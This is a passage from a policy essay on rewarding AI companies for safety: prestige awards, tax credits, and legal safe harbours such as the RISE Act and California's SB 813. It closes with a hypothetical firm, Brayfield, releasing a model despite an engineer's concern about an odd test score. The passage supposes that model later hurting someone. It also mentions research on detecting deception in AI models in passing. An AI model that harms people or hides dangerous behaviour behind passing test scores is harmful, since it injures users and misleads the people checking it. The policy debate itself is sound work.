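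Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game because a company cannot consistently fake technical achievements. This is plausible for research, which other scientists can check. But a company could win a medal for an excellent paper on detecting deception in AI models and still rush its next release. Performance Track also suggests that public honours attract companies that want recognition.

Arbel is right that the nuclear industry built its safety culture before regulators required it, but the industry's institute had a powerful regulator behind it. He also says that his measures would rule nothing out, although one of them would give companies with a good safety record "streamlined regulatory compliance". If that meant fewer checks, it would repeat the weakest part of OSHA's programme. The tax credits look more promising, because useful safety research benefits the public whatever the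 company's motive.

A safe harbour offers a more valuable reward by protecting companies from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil claims if they published certain details about their models. California's SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let private bodies certify AI models and give the developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or damage.

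Supporters of clear rules argue that they encourage careful companies to invest and give the others a standard to meet. That argument is good when the dangers are familiar and experts know which precautions work, but frontier AI changes too quickly for any list of precautions to stay complete.

Suppose Brayfield's engineer was right about the odd test score and the model later hurt someone. Brayfield had run every required test, so a simple safe harbour could protect it from the victim's lawsuit. Legislators could withdraw that protection when a company's records show that staff raised the danger and managers released the model without investigating. But managers would then have a reason to discourage staff from writing down their concerns. To counter that, the law could require a dated log of every safety concern and what managers did about it, and deny protection to a company whose engineers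 remember concerns that are missing from the log.
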